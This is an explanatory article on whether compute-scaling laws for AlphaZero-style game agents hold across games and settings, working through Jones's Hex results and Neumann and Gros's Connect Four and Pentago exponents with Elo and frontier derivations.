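# Do compute-scaling laws for game-playing AI hold across games, algorithms and training settings?

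## What a compute-scaling law for a game-playing agent says

A compute-scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a machine-learning system's performance to the compute used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Researchers fit the formula to a series of small training runs and extrapolate to estimate what an expensive run would achieve before paying for it. The best-known laws describe language models, whose prediction error falls as a power of compute. Jones (2021) brought this approach to games in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, which reported that agents trained on the board game Hex gain rating points at a steady rate with every tenfold increase in compute. It has since been an open question whether other games, learning algorithms and training settings show the same regularity.

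But "the same regularity" can mean several things, and readers can easily misread the published numbers if they don't know roughly how the agents learn and how researchers rate them.

### How AlphaZero learns

Most of the board-game evidence comes from a single algorithm, AlphaZero. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of a game but no human games to learn from. Its neural network's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) started at random values. For any board position *s*, the network outputs a list **p** of probabilities, one for each possible move, and a number *v* that estimates how the game will end, from −1 (loss) to +1 (win).

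AlphaZero uses these outputs to guide a Monte Carlo tree search before each move, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each simulation follows a path down the tree, favouring moves to which the network assigns high probability, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search uses that estimate to update the running averages for the moves that led there. After a fixed number of simulations (800 per move in the original training runs), the program converts the visit counts for the available moves into probabilities, which are the search's recommendation, **π**.

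Then comes self-play. The program plays both sides of a game, drawing each move from **π**, and at the end the rules supply a result *z*: −1, 0 or +1. Every position in the game now has two labels, the search's recommendation and the eventual result, and training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The squared term is large when the value estimate is far from the game's result. The middle term falls as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search, and the last term penalizes large parameters. The updated network guides the next round of searches. Implementations commonly keep recent positions in a replay buffer, as *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes, and sample training batches from it.

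A program can improve by imitating its own play with search, because the network plays more strongly with search than alone. This makes **π** a better training target than **p**. Training moves part of the search's advantage into the network, and a search guided by the improved network is stronger again. The advantage can be very large. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), the same small network rated 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move and 1,658 with none.

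The figure of 800 simulations is a hyperparameter, a setting chosen before training rather than learned by the network. Others are the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and the batch size (how many positions go into one step). Silver and colleagues reused one set of hyperparameters for chess, shogi and Go, changing only the amount of random exploration to suit the number of legal moves. This was an impressive demonstration of generality, but it doesn't guarantee that the settings suit every game or every network size equally well. Differences across network sizes are a problem for scaling laws, because a learning rate that helps small networks and hampers large ones would change the slope of the trend.

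### Elo and playing strength

In a two-player game there is no score to plot against compute, only results against particular opponents. The usual remedy is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. If agents A and B have ratings r_A and r_B, then A's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a 400-point lead gives 10/11, or odds of 10 to 1. The 1,593 points that search added in the chess example correspond to odds of roughly 9,600 to 1.

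The formula uses only differences between ratings, so researchers can choose any zero point. Jones set perfect play to zero, while other researchers set random play to zero, so a rating of −50 or +1,100 can't be interpreted without knowing which zero point was used.

The other quantity is playing strength, written γ, from a statistical model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry. It predicts the same expected score more simply:

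E_A = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, offer a helpful picture: each player holds γ lottery tickets, and one draw decides the game. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, spelled out the link between the two scales, r = 400 log₁₀ γ. To check it, divide the top and bottom of the strength formula by γ_A. The ratio γ_B/γ_A that appears is exactly 10^((r_B − r_A)/400), and the Elo formula comes back. (The AlphaZero paper prints its own Elo formula with *e* where the standard one has 10, which would make a 400-point lead worth odds of only 2.7 to 1. This is probably a slip of notation, but anyone converting ratings should check the base.)

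Both scales reduce an agent's ability to one number, which doesn't work for every game. In rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one rival and loses to another, ratings can't show which choice beats which. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that Elo can misrank players even without such a cycle. In an example like the paper's, A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. If each pair plays once, B averages 1.40 points and A averages 1.10, so the fitted ratings put B first, even though A beats B more often than not. An Elo rating therefore depends partly on the pool of opponents, and a scaling law is more convincing if it still holds when the opponents change.

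### From many training runs to one frontier

In Jones's experiments, each training run traces a rough S-shape rather than a straight line. The agent plays at random for a while, improves, then levels off. Small networks start improving after less compute than large ones, but they level off earlier and at a lower level of play.

To derive a scaling law, the experimenter trains networks of many sizes, saves snapshots during training, and records the compute used to reach each one. The snapshots play one another and receive Elo ratings. For each level of compute, the experimenter then keeps only the best agent that used that much or less. These agents trace the upper edge of all the S-curves, called the compute frontier, which the scaling law describes. Moving up the frontier generally means switching to a bigger network and stopping its training well before its performance levels off.

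A frontier depends on which networks and training runs the experiment includes. If the largest network is too small, the frontier flattens at that network's limit, even if the game allows stronger play. Taking a maximum also favours lucky runs, so Neumann and Gros repeated their analysis with ratings averaged over several random seeds. The exponents barely changed.

Neumann and Gros count compute by multiplying four quantities: the number of training steps, the new positions generated per step, the search simulations per move, and the compute needed to run the network once. They leave out the compute used by the training steps themselves, because their agents run the network forward about 2,000 times for every backward pass. Leaving out a constant fraction of the total shifts the frontier along the logarithmic compute axis without changing its slope, but the slope would change if the omitted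 fraction grew with network size.

### Turning an Elo slope into an exponent

Suppose the frontier is straight when one plots Elo against the logarithm of compute C:

r = s · log₁₀ C + b

Here s is the Elo slope, the points gained per tenfold increase in compute. Since γ = 10^(r/400), substitution gives

γ = 10^(b/400) · C^(s/400)

So a straight line in Elo is a power law in playing strength. The compute exponent is α = s/400, and the multiplier in front, 10^(b/400), is the coefficient. When two agents from the same frontier meet, the coefficient cancels:

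E_A = 1 / (1 + (C_B/C_A)^α)

When both agents are on the straight part of the frontier, one agent's edge over the other depends only on the ratio of their compute. An agent with twice its opponent's compute has the same edge whether the two budgets are small or large.

| Compute exponent | Elo slope | Expected score with 2× compute | Expected score with 10× compute | Compute ratio for 10-to-1 odds |
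|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 220 | 59% | 78% | 66× |
| 1 | 400 | 67% | 91% | 10× |
| 1.28 | about 510 | 71% | 95% | 6× |

The top row is what Neumann and Gros measured for two small board games, Connect Four and Pentago. The middle row is Jones's summary of the Hex result, that an agent with twice the compute wins about two thirds of the time. The bottom row follows from the slope of 510 that Jones fitted for Hex, which implies a slightly higher win rate of 71%. The last column shows how much the gap between 59% and 71% matters. To reach 10-to-1 odds, an agent needs 66 times its opponent's compute on the shallower frontier and six times on the steeper one.

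### Why the line has to end

An agent's win rate against a fixed opponent must flatten as it nears 100%, even if the agent keeps improving. This flattening comes from measuring strength by win rate, and using Elo largely removes it. Fogelson and colleagues make this point about chess engines, which may keep getting stronger long after their win rate against any human has stopped changing.

Perfect play also limits how far a scaling law can hold. A perfect player never turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. If opponents take each side equally often, nobody can average more than 50% against it. A power law with exponent 0.55 predicts that an agent with ten times the compute of a perfect player would score 78% against it, which is impossible. The Elo gap between random and perfect play is finite, because even a player who moves at random will very rarely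 play a perfect game by chance. A frontier that rises at a steady rate must therefore reach perfect play eventually. Neumann and Gros could observe this in Connect Four, which has a perfect solver. Their line went flat where the networks came within about ten Elo points of the solver. They rightly excluded the agents beyond that point from the fit, since including them would have understated the slope.

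Fogelson and colleagues suggest that strength may be unbounded in games whose optimal strategy is unknown. The odds of winning can grow without limit against an opponent that never finds the right moves. But chess and Go have perfect strategies whether or not anyone has found them, so it seems safer to say that no ceiling is in sight. Silver and colleagues also note that the many draws in high-level chess compress the Elo scale. Two strong engines that draw nearly every game get nearly equal ratings, even if one plays better. A chess frontier could therefore start to flatten some way short of perfect play.

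### Three exponents that are easy to confuse

Papers in this area report several "scaling exponents", often all between 0 and 1, and they answer different questions.

The compute exponent, α_C, derived above, describes how strength grows with compute along the frontier, where network size is free to change. The size exponent, α_N, describes how strength grows with the number of parameters, N, when every network has trained for long enough that more compute would not help. The best network size grows as a power of compute, and the allocation exponent is that power. An experimenter can use it to divide a compute budget between a larger network and longer training.

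Neumann and Gros connect the three exponents. Strength grows as N^α_N for fully trained networks and as C^α_C along the frontier. If the networks on the frontier also gain strength with size at the rate α_N, then N^α_N is proportional to C^α_C there, and the best size grows as C to the power α_C/α_N. That condition is not guaranteed, because frontier agents stop training early and α_N comes from fully trained ones. It holds when early stopping reduces the strength of large and small networks by the same fraction. For Connect Four, the measured sizes fit the prediction.

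The three Connect Four exponents measure very different things. With α_C = 0.55, ten times the compute multiplies strength by about 3.5. With α_N = 0.88, ten times the parameters, fully trained, multiplies strength by about 7.6. The allocation exponent is 0.62, so with ten times the compute, the best network size is about 4.2 times as large, which leaves a factor of about 2.4 for additional training positions. Because the 0.62 describes network growth, it isn't comparable to a compute exponent from another paper that describes playing strength.

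### Four things "the law generalises" can mean

The weakest claim is that two games share a functional form, meaning that Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute over some range in both, though the slopes may differ. A stronger claim is that they share an exponent, so that doubling compute multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor in each. An even stronger claim is that they also share a coefficient, so that the same compute gives the same rating in both games. (This only makes sense if the two Elo scales have a common zero, such as random play.) The fourth claim, held-out prediction, compares a law with new data rather than with another law. It holds if the fitted line correctly forecasts the results of training runs not used in the fit.

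Two invented games, Lattice and Harbour, show how these can differ. The ratings are Elo points above random play. The researcher fits a line to the first three columns and tests it on the last.

| Game | 10¹³ FLOPs | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | Forecast for 10¹⁶ | Result at 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 1,300 |
| Harbour | 100 | 500 | 900 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Harbour, new rules | 100 | 300 | 500 | 700 | 700 |

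Over the fitted range, the scaling laws for Lattice and Harbour have the same form and the same exponent, 1. Their coefficients differ, and a Harbour agent needs about 5.6 times as much compute as a Lattice agent to be equally far above random play. The forecast succeeds in Harbour but misses by 300 points in Lattice, where perfect play is at 1,300. A reader could not have predicted that miss from the first three columns.

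If Harbour's rules were changed so that each tenfold increase in compute added only 200 points, the exponent would drop to 0.5 and no longer match Lattice's, but the forecast from Harbour's own small runs would be exactly right. A researcher who had only one Harbour run, at 10¹³ FLOPs, and took the slope from Lattice would forecast 1,300 points, which is 600 too high. So a law can be excellent for planning within each game even if none of its numbers carry over to another.

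Real results can be mixed in this way too. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) fitted straight Elo lines in two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax, with random play set at zero in both. The slopes are close, at 241 and 224 points per tenfold increase in compute (exponents of about 0.60 and 0.56), but at 10¹⁸ FLOPs the Craftax line is about 890 points higher. The form of the law therefore carries over between the games and the exponent nearly does, but the coefficient does not. Zheng and colleagues consider the remaining test, whether the fitted line predicts larger runs, the most important, and they criticise earlier work on reinforcement learning for seldom trying it.

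## Hex: one law across seven board sizes

Jones had already run a version of that test in 2021, varying board size instead of budget. He fitted a law to agents trained on small Hex boards and checked how well it predicted results on larger ones. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, and the first to connect their own two sides with an unbroken chain wins. Hex suits this test because a larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. It is also easy to program for a graphics processor (GPU), whereas chess, shogi and Go have special rules, such as castling in chess, that complicate the code and make bugs more likely.

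### About 200 networks and 700 million games

Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. After preliminary runs, he capped the network size for each board, at four layers of two neurons for 3×3 and at the largest size for 9×9. Each run ended when it reached a limit on training positions or compute. He saved 2,800 snapshots in total, at exponentially spaced amounts of compute. The training took about 500 GPU-hours on consumer cards, and the fastest 9×9 run came within 50 Elo points of perfect play in about three hours on one card.

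Each snapshot then played 1,024 games against every other snapshot trained on the same board, half with each colour. These matches totalled about 700 million games and took another 100 GPU-hours. For two evenly matched agents, the standard error of the score over 1,024 games is about 1.6 percentage points, or 11 Elo points, so sampling noise is small compared with the gaps that the law describes.

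Agents trained on different board sizes can't play each other, so their ratings need a common reference point. Jones used MoHex, an established Hex program that can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9, which is why he stopped at that size. Hex can't end in a draw, and with perfect play the first player always wins. Human players offset this advantage by letting the second player swap sides after the opening move. Jones's agents played without that rule and met in pairs of games with the colours reversed, so two perfect players would each win once. When Jones writes that his best agents "draw" MoHex, he means that they win about half their games against it.

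He checked this with 128 games per agent, which gives a 90% interval of about ±7 percentage points, or ±50 Elo points. *Evaluation beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) reports a sharper check on four of the 9×9 agents. A perfect player who moves first always wins. Moving first, three of the agents beat MoHex in 92% of games and the fourth in 77%. If they lost every game as second player, the three would be about 27 Elo points below perfect play and the fourth about 81. The anchor therefore rates the agents slightly too high, but random play on a 9×9 board is nearly 2,000 points below perfect play, so a shift of this size at the top hardly changes the shape of the frontier.

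### Five numbers for seven frontiers

On every board the compute frontier has the same outline: flat at the level of random play, then a straight climb, then flat again at perfect play. Jones first tried straight lines, but the flat ends spoiled the estimate of the slope. Smooth S-curves fitted well and were hard to interpret. He settled on a model with a sharp bend at each end, which fitted as well as the S-curves. For a board of width b and training compute C, the fitted lines are

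floor = 570 − 270·b

incline = 510·log₁₀ C − 430·b − 4,400

The predicted rating follows the incline but can't drop below the floor (random play) or rise above zero (perfect play). For example, 10¹⁵ FLOPs on a 9×9 board gives a predicted rating of 7,650 − 3,870 − 4,400 = −620.

Setting the incline to zero gives the compute needed for perfect play:

log₁₀ C = (430·b + 4,400) / 510

Each step up in board width adds 430/510, or 0.84, to the right-hand side, and 10^0.84 is about 7. So perfect play takes about seven times as much compute on each successive board. The six steps from 3×3 to 9×9 multiply the compute required by about 115,000.

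The values below all follow from the fitted model. A decade is a tenfold increase in compute.

| Board | Rating of random play | Compute where the climb starts | Compute for perfect play | Length of the climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −240 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 0.5 decades |
| 5×5 | −780 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹² | 1.5 decades |
| 7×7 | −1,320 | 9 × 10¹¹ | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 2.6 decades |
| 9×9 | −1,860 | 3.7 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 3.6 decades |

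On every board, the compute limit for a single run was between 4 and 30 times the fitted estimate of the compute needed for perfect play, so the experiment covered the full range over which performance improves with compute and part of the plateau beyond it.

The seven frontiers share a functional form and a compute exponent of about 1.28. Their coefficients differ in a regular way, with each extra row and column lowering the line by 430 points. This regularity was the new result. Earlier scaling laws held the task fixed and varied the model, while this one can also be used to predict how much more compute a harder version of the task will need.

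The shared exponent deserves some caution because the model fits one slope to all the boards, and Jones did not report a separate slope for each. The fitted curves track the observed frontiers closely enough to make a single slope a good approximation, but the smallest boards provide little test of it. On 3×3, performance rises by 240 Elo points over half an order of magnitude of compute, so most of the information about the slope must come from the larger boards.

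### Two derived figures that do not match the fit

Jones also describes the fit in words, using four derived quantities. The slope of roughly 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute and the sevenfold rise in the compute needed for perfect play agree with the fitted values, but the other two quantities do not.

According to his text, the compute at which agents first improve on random play rises fourfold per board step. In the model this is the point where the incline meets the floor:

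log₁₀ C = (160·b + 4,970) / 510

Each step up in board size adds 160/510, or about 0.31, orders of magnitude, which is a factor of about 2.1. Over six steps, this gives about 76-fold growth, compared with 4,096-fold at a factor of four per step. The text also gives 500 Elo per step as the growth in the gap between random and perfect play, but the fitted floor falls by only 270 Elo per step.

The fitted values are almost certainly the right ones. The paper's charts place random play on the 9×9 board about 2,000 points below perfect play. Starting from the same gap on 3×3, adding 270 points per step in board size gives 1,860, while adding 500 gives 3,240. The figures in the text also can't all be true together. If each step multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven and the compute at which play starts to improve by four, the range between them grows by log₁₀(7/4), or 0.24 decades.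 At 510 points per decade, that adds 124 points to the gap, far short of 500. The sevenfold figure is safe to use when planning a run, but it is better to recompute the other two from the table of fitted parameters.

### Forecasting large boards from small ones

Fitting all seven boards at once shows only that one formula can summarise them. To test whether the formula could also predict results, Jones fitted it to the smaller boards and compared its forecasts with the frontiers on larger ones. He started with two boards, the minimum needed to separate the effect of board width from the constant term, then added one at a time. The error, measured as residual variance, started small and shrank roughly exponentially with each board added, on a chart whose scale runs from 0.3 down to 0.003.

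The extra boards help because an error in the estimated shift grows with each step of extrapolation. Suppose the first two boards gave a shift of 480 points per step instead of 430. Five steps later, at 9×9, the forecast line would be 250 points too low, overestimating the compute needed for any given rating by a factor of three. A fit to boards up to 7×7 has to extrapolate only two steps to reach 9×9. That forecast is still useful, because perfect play on 9×9 takes about 49 times as much compute as on 7×7.

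This is good evidence that the law extrapolates across board sizes, with two reservations. First, the forecasts were retrospective. Jones chose the form of the model after exploring several alternatives, and he set the network size limits for the large boards from preliminary runs on those boards. A forecaster who had seen only the small boards would have had to guess both. Second, residual variance over a whole frontier is a fairly lenient measure. The upper end of the frontier is zero by definition, so a forecast's score reflects how well it matches the flat stretch at perfect play as well as the rise before it.

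Extrapolated to the standard 11×11 board, the formula gives about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs for perfect play, again 49 times the compute needed two sizes below, on 9×9. But MoHex doesn't guarantee perfect play on 11×11, so nobody could check the forecast against the same reference point.

### Twice the compute, two thirds of the games

Jones noticed that his two-thirds rule of thumb resembles a toy model, which he credits to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In the model, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If player A has twice as much compute as player B, A draws two thirds of the numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the highest, so A wins two thirds of the time.

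The same reasoning applies to any two compute budgets. If A makes C_A draws and B makes C_B, A wins with probability C_A / (C_A + C_B), which is the strength formula from the previous section with playing strength equal to compute. The toy model therefore implies a compute exponent of exactly 1, or 400 Elo per decade, whereas Jones's own fit gives 510. Neumann and Gros noticed the same discrepancy. At the fitted slope, doubling the compute multiplies the odds by 2.42 instead of 2, and winning two thirds of the games takes only 1.7 times the opponent's compute.

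The gap between win rates of 67% and 71% hardly matters for a single doubling of compute, but it grows with the compute ratio. With 100 times the compute, the toy model gives odds of 100 to 1, while the fitted slope gives about 355 to 1. On the 9×9 board, over the range of compute that takes an agent from random to perfect play, a slope of 400 would raise its rating by about 1,460 points, which is 400 short of the actual difference.

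Jones suggested that Hex might reduce to a toy model in which each agent has a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and the agent with the better strategy wins. To match the measured slope, the pool would have to grow 2.4-fold, rather than double, whenever compute doubled. Nothing in the model explains this faster growth. On the evidence he had, Jones called the resemblance "serendipity", and he hoped to see the model tested in other games. Neumann and Gros later measured exponents of 0.55 in Connect Four and Pentago, which are further from the model's value of 1 than the Hex result is, and below it rather than above.

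### The same agents, scored against one opponent

The slope of 510 also depends on the pool of opponents used to compute the ratings, and the number of agents in that pool differed between boards. Jones worried that this might have produced the tidy frontiers, particularly if some agents beat each other in cycles. So he rated every agent again using only games against a single top-rated agent, with about 64,000 games for each.

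| Quantity | All agents play each other | One top-rated opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, Elo per decade | 510 | 600 |
| Compute exponent | 1.28 | 1.5 |
| Expected score with 2× compute | 71% | 74% |
| Shift of the incline per board step | −430 | −590 |
| Rise in the cost of perfect play per step | 7× | 9.6× |
| Growth in the random-to-perfect gap per step | 270 | 330 |

The frontiers were noisier but had the same form, and Jones concluded that cycles among the agents had not produced the pattern. That seems right about the shape, but the exponent changed by 18% even though the agents, their training and their compute all stayed the same.

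Some of that movement may be noise in the ratings of the weakest agents. By the Elo formula, an agent 2,000 points down wins one game in 100,000 (the paper's figure of one in a million looks like a mistake). A random player 1,860 points down would win about one game in 45,000, so its rating after 64,000 games depends on whether it won none, one or two. Neither slope has an error bar, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference this noise explains. Whatever the cause, two studies of Hex could report exponents of 1.28 and 1.5 for identical agents if they rated them differently.

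### Trading training compute for search during play

All the ratings so far come from agents that ran 64 search simulations per move, in training and in the rating games alike. At the suggestion of Jared Kaplan, who had worked on the scaling laws for language models, Jones also varied the search during play. He took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and let each play with search trees of between 1 and 512 nodes. Each snapshot's rating traced an S-curve as its tree grew. He then asked which combinations of training compute C and play-time compute T reach a given rating most cheaply, and found a straight-line trade-off between their logarithms:

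log₁₀ T = 29 − 1.2·log₁₀ C + 0.004·Elo

Multiplying the training compute by 10 cuts the play-time compute needed to reach a given rating by a factor of 10^1.2, which Jones gives as about 15. The saving ends when the search tree has shrunk to a single node and the network is playing without lookahead.

The exchange rate surprised him because he had thought play-time compute was much cheaper than training compute. His explanation is that search during play has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves across every position it might meet.

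Solved for the rating, the same equation gives a gain of 1.2/0.004, or about 300 points, for a tenfold increase in training compute with play-time compute held fixed. That is well below the main result's slope of 510. (The coefficients are heavily rounded, so the true figure could lie anywhere between about 255 and 360.) A tenfold increase in play-time compute adds about 250 points. The main experiment instead fixed the number of simulations, each of which runs the network once, so the bigger networks along the frontier also used more compute on every move. Part of the slope of 510 therefore comes from extra play-time compute, even though the horizontal axis counts only training compute.

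Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* replicated and extended this experiment, fitting S-curves in both kinds of compute where Jones had fitted a straight line. It found that the exchange rate between them depends on how strong the agent is. Among weak agents, cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 40 times as much play-time compute. Among strong ones, cutting training compute by a factor of 40 requires only about 13 times as much. At perfect play, one kind of compute can no longer be traded for the other, and a single combination uses the least compute. Epoch AI also found that enlarging the network alone stops helping at around −500 Elo, and that agents need a larger search tree to improve further. Jones's factor of 15 is best read as an average over the middle of the range.

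### An unusual version of AlphaZero

These agents differ from the AlphaZero of the chess and Go results in more than size.

| Setting | Hex agents | More usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Search simulations per move | 64 | 800 in AlphaZero |
| Exploration constant | 1/16 | 2 |
| Positions per training step (batch size) | about 32,000 | about 1,000 |
| Replay buffer | about 2 million positions | a much larger buffer, or a league of past agents |
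| Network | 500,000 parameters suffice for perfect play on 9×9 | about 20 million in ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation for Go |

Most of these choices follow from the small networks. When the network is tiny, running the game and the search takes up much of the time, so Jones moved both onto the GPU and played about 32,000 boards in parallel. He chose the large batch size by measuring the gradient noise scale, which estimates how many positions a training step can usefully average over. He also changed the search so that 64 simulations were enough. In ordinary AlphaZero, a strong move discovered late needs many more visits before the visit counts reflect its value. Jones's version solves a small optimisation problem at each node, so the search reflects that value sooner. The exploration constant sets how much weight the search gives to the network's initial move probabilities relative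 to its own results. A low value worked best, but Jones did not know whether this was due to the modified search or a quirk of his set-up. He also did not know why a buffer holding only the last 64 steps of play was enough to keep training stable.

He ran no systematic comparisons to isolate the effect of these changes. He argued that he wasn't claiming to have a better Hex program, and that the implementation needed only to reach perfect play, which it did. That shows the frontiers end in the right place, but not whether a more conventional AlphaZero would also gain 510 points per decade of compute. Two implementations can both reach perfect play and still differ in how their compute needs grow along the way.

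The settings might also affect the comparison between boards. All runs used the same learning rate, 0.001, and the same batch size, although the noise scale was measured at about 32,000 only on the largest boards. If it was lower on the small boards, those runs wasted compute on oversized batches, and with better-chosen batches, perfect play on 3×3 would have needed less compute than the fit estimates. The compute needed would then rise more than sevenfold with each step in board size.

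### What Jones left open

Before the experiment, Jones did not know whether performance would rise smoothly or in jumps. A jump at some level of compute might mean that agents had achieved a key insight, and a jump at some board size might mark the minimum complexity at which such an insight becomes available. He saw neither kind of jump, but said the smoothness could be specific to Hex and its simple rules, and he wanted to see other games tested for it.

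A smooth frontier doesn't rule out sudden insights, because each frontier is the maximum over many runs. If different networks made the same leap at different amounts of compute, the maximum would still rise gradually. Single runs are more informative. Lovering and colleagues took 9×9 agents from successive stages of training and tested them on positions they could win only by using a known Hex pattern. One such pattern is the bridge, a pair of stones with two empty cells between them. The opponent can't cut it, because if they fill one cell, the owner fills the other. The agents passed these tests more often as training went on and their Elo ratings rose. At least for these patterns, the skill seems to have built up gradually within a run as well.

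## Connect Four and Pentago: nearly equal exponents in two unlike games

Jones's seven boards are all Hex boards, so his slope could be peculiar to that game. Neumann and Gros looked for the same kind of law in Connect Four and Pentago by training AlphaZero on both. In Connect Four, players drop discs into the seven columns of an upright grid, and the first to line up four wins. Pentago uses a 6×6 board made of four 3×3 blocks. On each turn, a player places a marble and then rotates one block 90 degrees, and five in a row wins.

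The rotation gives Pentago players far more moves to choose from each turn. On an empty board, a player has 288 options, combining any of 36 cells with any of four blocks and two directions. A Connect Four player never has more than seven. Pentago games are also shorter, averaging 16.8 moves in training compared with 25.4 for Connect Four. Both games require little enough compute to allow many training runs on a modest budget, and both have solvers that play perfectly or nearly so, which lets an experimenter judge how close trained agents are to perfect play.

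### One recipe for both games

The networks were fully connected, with two shared hidden layers followed by one more for the move probabilities and another for the value estimate. Neumann and Gros varied only the width of these layers, from 4 to 256 neurons. They kept the depth fixed because earlier work on language models had found that a network's shape matters little once it has at least two layers. These widths imply about 600 to 230,000 parameters in Connect Four and 1,900 to 300,000 in Pentago, where the network needs 288 move outputs instead of seven. They repeated each training run with six random seeds.

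Most other settings came from the example code in OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games and learning algorithms. Every network used 300 search simulations per move, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 1,024 positions. To speed up training, Neumann and Gros kept each position in the replay buffer for ten training steps instead of the suggested three.

The temperature drop was the only setting tuned separately for each game. Early in a self-play game, the program picks moves at random in proportion to the search's visit counts, which keeps the training data varied. After the temperature drop, it always plays the most-visited move. The switch came after 15 turns in Connect Four and 5 in Pentago, or about 59% and 30% of an average game. This setting strongly affected how well agents learned within a run's 10,000 training steps.

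The agents then played one another for ratings, in pools of 1,326 agents for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago. Two deterministic agents would repeat the same game every time, so the agents chose each move with probability proportional to the fourth power of its visit count (a match temperature of 0.25). A move with twice the visits was 16 times as likely. At this temperature, roughly 5% of games or fewer were repeats.

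### The same three exponents in each game

| Exponent | Connect Four | Pentago | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.88 | 0.87 | With twice the parameters, an agent scores about 65% |
| Compute | 0.55 | 0.55 | With twice the compute, an agent scores about 59% |
| Allocation | 0.62 | 0.63 | With ten times the compute, the best network is just over four times as large |

To measure the size exponent, Neumann and Gros trained every network for the full 10,000 steps and plotted Elo against the number of parameters. The points followed a straight line until the agents came close to perfect play. Straight lines also appeared much earlier in training, but they were shallower. The exponent was levelling off by the end of training, but stopping sooner would have given a smaller value.

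The compute exponent is based only on self-play and leaves out the training steps, which take much less compute. The buffer holds 65,536 positions and keeps each for ten steps, so about 6,550 new positions arrive between training steps. At 300 simulations each, generating them takes nearly two million network evaluations, while a training step processes only 1,024 positions. That ratio is the same for both games and every network size, so leaving out the training steps can't explain why the two slopes agree. The count also assumes the full 300 simulations for every move, although the search needs fewer near the end of a game, when it has already explored every possible continuation.

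The slope barely changed when they drew the frontier from ratings averaged over the six seeds, so the law also describes what someone who can afford a single run should expect. (Zheng and colleagues later avoided taking a maximum over runs. At each level of compute, they fitted a parabola to the results for different network sizes and used its peak.)

Larger networks learned more from the same number of training positions, but they needed more positions to reach the frontier. If self-play compute is proportional to network size times positions, the exponents imply that a frontier network with ten times the parameters needs about four times as many positions.

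### Deriving the best network size

The allocation exponent is the compute exponent divided by the size exponent, provided that stopping early costs networks of every size the same fraction of their strength. To see why, write the strength of a fully trained network as A · N^α_N and that of a frontier agent as B · C^α_C. If a network touches the frontier at a fraction f of its full strength, then

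f · A · N^α_N = B · C^α_C

If f is the same for every network size, it is just another constant, and solving for N gives

N ∝ C^(α_C/α_N)

The predicted exponent is 0.55/0.88, or about 0.62, in Connect Four and 0.55/0.87, or about 0.63, in Pentago.

The result depends on the assumption that f is constant. If larger networks touched the frontier at a smaller fraction of their full strength, with f falling as N^−0.1, the allocation exponent would be 0.55/0.78, or 0.71. The best network would then grow about fivefold with each tenfold increase in compute.

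Neumann and Gros checked the prediction against the sizes of the agents that actually made up the frontier. They set the slope to the predicted value and fitted only the coefficient, and the line matched the data closely in both games. This is reasonable evidence that f stays roughly constant over the range they measured, though a separately fitted slope would have made a sharper test. A single line describes both games, so a given compute budget calls for about the same size of network in Connect Four as in Pentago. The games therefore agree on the coefficient of this law as well as its exponent. (Neumann and Gros also extended the line to the original AlphaZero, far outside the range of their data.)

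### Checks against perfect players

In Connect Four, games against the perfect solver confirmed that the scaling line flattens because agents are nearing perfect play, not because large networks fail to train. Pentago's solution is a four-terabyte database that covers only the early part of the game, so Neumann and Gros built a benchmark player that used the database for the first 17 moves and then their best trained agent with ten times the usual search. The largest networks levelled off near this player's strength. The benchmark is probably close to perfect, but its later moves come from one of the agents it was meant to test, so the Pentago ceiling is less certain than the one in Connect Four.

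The slope itself might also have reflected the pool of opponents. All the agents had learned by the same method and might have shared weaknesses, in which case their ratings would be a poor guide to their play against anyone else. Rating them only against the perfect solver did not work, because the weakest agent was almost 1,200 points below it and could expect to win about one game in a thousand. Several agents never won, so their ratings were minus infinity.

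So Neumann and Gros made a set of weaker solvers. For each legal move *a* in position *s*, the Connect Four solver gives a score *q*, equal to 42 minus the number of turns until one side can force a win, with a minus sign if the winner is the opponent. Each graded solver then chose its moves with probability

π(s, a) ∝ e^(q(s, a)/T)

At T = 0 it plays perfectly, and at very high T it plays at random. In between, it makes mistakes but tends to avoid the worst ones. At T = 10, for example, it is about 600 times as likely to choose a move that wins in ten turns as one that loses in ten.

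They recalculated the ratings without any games between two AlphaZero agents, and the size exponent was almost identical. The exponent was less stable in Hex, where Jones's estimate rose from 1.28 to 1.5 when he rated agents against a single opponent. But the check covered only the size exponent in Connect Four. The graded solvers also share one underlying strategy, which may be why the ratings of small networks were somewhat more scattered.

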